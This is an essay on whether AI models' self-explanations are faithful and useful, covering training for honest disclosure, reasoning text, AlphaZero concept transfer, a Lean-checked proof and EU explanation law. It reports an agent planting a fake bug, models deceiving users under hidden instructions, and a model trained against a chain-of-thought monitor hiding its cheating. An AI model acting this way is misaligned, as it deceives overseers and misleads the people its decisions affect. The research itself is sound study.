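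In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. The model then took over and had to summarize progress. A second test gave the model professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive users. Scores run from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for open deception. The last column shows scores after the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "honest" and "ethical" from the trained model.

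| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Removing the vectors from the original model made no difference in the planted-bug test and raised its score to 0.48 in the other test. The concepts added during training therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the first test and some of it in the second.

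The model's reports became more truthful in one sense, because it more often admitted that the bug was fake. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't test whether it became better at explaining why it acts. The training reflections described principles the model ought to follow and weren't based on any measurement of what had caused its behavior. The training brought its behavior closer to those principles. If the trained model says it disclosed the fake bug because honesty matters, this is more likely to be true than before, because representations of honesty now help produce the disclosure.

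*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) offers similar evidence, since models trained to produce such reactions also changed how they negotiated. Li and colleagues suggest using this effect deliberately, by training behaviour to match explanations that people would endorse. A lender might prefer this, because if its model wrongly reports that it ignores religion, making the report true is better than training the model to report that it uses religion. But someone still has to check that the decisions have changed, because the training could make the explanation more convincing without removing the bias.

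### Honest reports or acceptable wording?

Dingeto rewarded an autoencoder's verbalizer for claims that mattered to the reconstruction and saw a minor case of a model learning acceptable wording. The score rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, and a separate check of individual claims found no improvement. Dingeto also cites 2025 research by Baker and colleagues, in which a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought learned to hide its cheating better instead of becoming honest.

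Barak and colleagues reply that an honest confession is usually the easiest way to satisfy the judge. This argument is most convincing for misconduct that leaves evidence, such as a false word count. When religion has influenced a loan model's decision, there is no equivalent evidence. The model can write "the debts were too high" as easily as "the applicant's religion counted", and a judge who reads only the application and the answer may find the explanation about debt more believable.

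Rewards based on reruns don't have this weakness, because a model earns nothing for citing the debt if changing the debt doesn't change the decision. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes doing this on a large scale at Transluce, an AI research organization. A separate model would learn from a huge number of experiments on the model under study. Each experiment would be written as a program, and running it would give the correct answer. The model under study would get no reward for how it words its explanations. But the separate model might lack the advantage that Li and colleagues found when models explained themselves.

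Such rewards cover only the influences that someone has thought to test, and Cheah and colleagues found that disclosure carried over poorly from one kind of influence to another. A lender that trains its model to disclose the effects of religion and postcode should therefore test whether it also discloses an influence absent from the training, such as the tone of the application.

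## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Even a true explanation helps readers only if they understand it correctly and can act better because of it. Explanations can do this. With Singh and colleagues' coffee-making agents, pictures of what an agent expected helped people find the fault. Language models mostly give people text, and readers have to work out for themselves how one sentence led to the next.

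### What readers infer from reasoning text

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced later ones. They used 30 chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school mathematics problems. To measure influence, they removed one earlier sentence $c$, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. The target depended on $c$ if its meaning changed:

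$$\text{meaning}\big(f(S \setminus \{c\})\big) \neq \text{meaning}\big(f(S)\big).$$

Here $S$ is the problem plus every sentence before the target, $f$ gives the model's next sentence, and $S \setminus \{c\}$ is the same text without $c$. The researchers turned off random sampling, so only removing $c$ could change the result.

Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered the same 50 questions. For each question, they read a text up to a target sentence and picked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Technical education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no measurable difference. On 25 questions, at least half the participants agreed on an answer,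 but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began the next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". A reader might well pick a different sentence, the one that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. The model wrote much the same target without that one, presumably because the number is also in the prompt.

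The example also shows a limit of the experiment, which measured changes to the next sentence, not to the answer. Both models solved all the problems, and someone who picks the wrong sentence here may still understand why the answer is 540 metres. The difficulty also depends partly on which model wrote the text. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

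Levy and colleagues recommend treating reasoning text as "an artifact to be investigated". This is good advice for anyone trying to find the sentence where a chain of thought went wrong, because people seem to be bad at identifying it by intuition. Someone using an open-weight model can delete the suspect sentence and see how the output changes.

### Persuasion and better decisions

The participants in that experiment didn't have to decide whether to trust an answer. On that question, Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, *Arguments that Alter Minds* and *When AI Persuades*, which found that people often consider a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong. They warn that this may make people worse at noticing errors.

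Researchers have to measure decisions as well as confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user decides whether to accept each answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| All answers accepted | 76 | 88 |
| Correct decisions by the user | 80 | 76 |

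The explanations increase the user's trust, so they would do well in a survey of trust, but the user makes four more mistakes. The result also depends on the model's accuracy. The explanations raise acceptance of right answers by 5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 40. If the model were right more than about 89% of the time, they would increase the number of correct decisions, although the user would still catch fewer of the model's errors. Persuasive explanations could therefore seem more helpful as models improve, while the remaining errors become harder to catch.

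### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed judging self-explanations partly by their "actionability", or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For instance, a model might present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. To test whether such explanations help, they suggest comparing people's accuracy, speed, workload and harmful mistakes with and without them.

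They also argue that the usual tests of faithfulness, which change the input and check the output, do not suit language models. These tests depend on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified.

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice, so a single run is weak evidence about its reasoning.
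- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a researcher who deletes a word can't be sure that its meaning made the difference.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. But a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Models can still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.

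These problems are a better reason to design the tests carefully than to doubt all their results. Researchers can repeat each run many times and compare an important edit with a trivial one, such as moving a comma. The sentiment example may even show a test working, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. If an explanation attributes a prediction to certain words, but removing them doesn't change the prediction, the explanation is probably unfaithful.

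Causes that work together are harder to identify. If a model rejects only applicants who have both a low income and a certain postcode, changing either one reverses the decision, even though neither is the whole cause. Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no details would require 1,024 versions of the application.

Herrewijnen and colleagues oppose replacing faithfulness with usefulness, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". But they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, rather than as faithful accounts of how the model reasoned. This works for the doctor, who can check the argument against the patient's test results. If the argument is sound, it doesn't matter whether the model used it to reach its answer.

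A good argument for a decision doesn't help in a dispute. An applicant who suspects that religion counted against them learns nothing from the lender's argument for rejection, because a biased lender could give the same one. An accident investigator has a similar problem. Naderi and colleagues' game agent walked into lava because dying carried no penalty. If the agent had been able to write and had said it misjudged the distance, its developers might have improved its vision without preventing the deaths.

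The doctor is deciding about the patient, while the applicant and the investigator need to know how the system behaves in other cases. The applicant wants to know what the system would have decided if their religion had been different, and the investigator wants to know whether a repair will work. An explanation is useful to them only if it identifies the true cause, and they can't judge that by how helpful it seems.

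### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

Some decisions may depend on ideas that people don't have. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas in AlphaZero's activations and teach them to grandmasters.

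AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one, and recorded the activations at each step $t$, $z_t^+$ for the first and $z_t^-$ for the second. They then looked for a direction $v$, with as few active parts as possible, that was at least as strong throughout the preferred continuation:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T.$$

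Each direction might represent the idea behind a plan, but many represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find teachable ones, the researchers collected other positions in which the same direction separated the better plan from the worse one. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right moves, on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

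The researchers then tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both stages.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

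| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined share of correct solutions rose from 25% to 47%, counting a solution as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero chose. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position enough that White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Players normally avoid such a trade, and this one would have lost the game without the pawn's advance.

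Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. They could have tested this with a second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. They did make that comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones.

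The experiment suggests that a system can meet the third condition, that its knowledge is expressible to the listener, without putting it into words. The researchers described some concepts in words, but they warn that the descriptions may be incomplete. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's move in similar positions, the kind of gain simulatability tests measure. Few listeners are so close to a system's level, though, and puzzles would be little use to someone who wanted to contest a decision.

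### Proofs that people checked before they understood them

Mathematicians faced a more extreme version of this problem in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and there was no paper for people to read.

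Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks that finished without errors the next day. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and both Lean's own checker and an independently written one accepted the proof. Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but the version of 22 November still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Alpöge first said a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge later said this was a joke and the real length was 60,000 pages.

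*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) includes some reactions to the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked it the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected it to stand but thought extracting its ideas would take years.

Others doubt that such a result should count as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Human mathematics does not always meet that standard either. According to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, nobody understands the whole of some papers with 20 authors, because each author understands only their own part.

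The Riemann proof meets the fifth condition, that someone can check the report, without yet meeting the third. This is possible because a proof is a justification. It shows that the theorem is true without having to explain why Claude tried one approach rather than another. Most decisions can't be checked this way. No program can verify that a loan decision was right, because nobody has a complete formal definition of a right decision.

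Even in mathematics, a readable account may not match what the computer checked. Torres describes an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI released a written proof and a computer-checked proof in Lean, and the paper shows that the two don't correspond. A reader who knew that a computer had approved a proof could wrongly conclude that it had approved the written one. The written proof resembles an unfaithful self-explanation, except that anyone can compare it with the Lean proof.

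### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets this to mean that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press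 release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a detailed step-by-step description isn't enough either. It also notes that if the company reported one profile to the customer but used another, the company must explain how it arrived at the one it used. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

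The Court therefore asks for an explanation that is both faithful and intelligible. If a lender's model rejected an applicant because of their postcode, the lender could not meet this standard by saying that the applicant's income was too low, even if that sounded reasonable.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right, for people significantly affected by a decision that relies on a high-risk AI system, such as one used to assess creditworthiness. The text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that, unlike the GDPR rule, this right also applies when a human makes the final decision.

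It is less clear when people can use this right. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. The Digital Omnibus, a European Union regulation signed in July 2026, postponed several parts of the Act but not this article. But the rules that classify systems such as credit scorers as high-risk won't apply until 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. For most systems already in use by that date, the Act will apply only if their design later changes significantly.

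### Which methods could meet these requirements?

The courier with two routes could satisfy the Court in a sentence or two, because its equation is the procedure it applied. This would be much harder for a language model that decides on loans. The model's own explanation is short and readable, but it may omit what decided the case. An attribution graph is closer to the actual procedure, but only an expert could read it, and most prompts don't yield a satisfying one. Natural language autoencoders produce readable text, but it hardly ever connects a cause with its effect.

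Rerunning the decision with different data is probably the best available method, and it provides the kind of information the Court suggested. A lender might report that its model approved the application in 3 of 50 runs as submitted, in 46 of 50 with debts €2,000 lower, and in 4 of 50 with the sentence about religion removed. An applicant could understand this and challenge it by asking for another run. The lender could have a language model put the results into plain words, as long as someone checks the wording against the numbers.

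But this method tests only the details that someone thought to change, and 50 runs would be too few to rule out a small effect of religion. It shows what the decision depended on but not how the model reached it. Courts will have to decide whether that counts as explaining the procedure.

Article 86 also requires an account of the system's role, and the lender's records may be more useful for this than anything inside the model. They can show what the model recommended, what the loan officer read and how often officers overrule the model. If officers follow the model in 99 of 100 cases, a letter saying that a person made the decision would be a poor description of the system's role.
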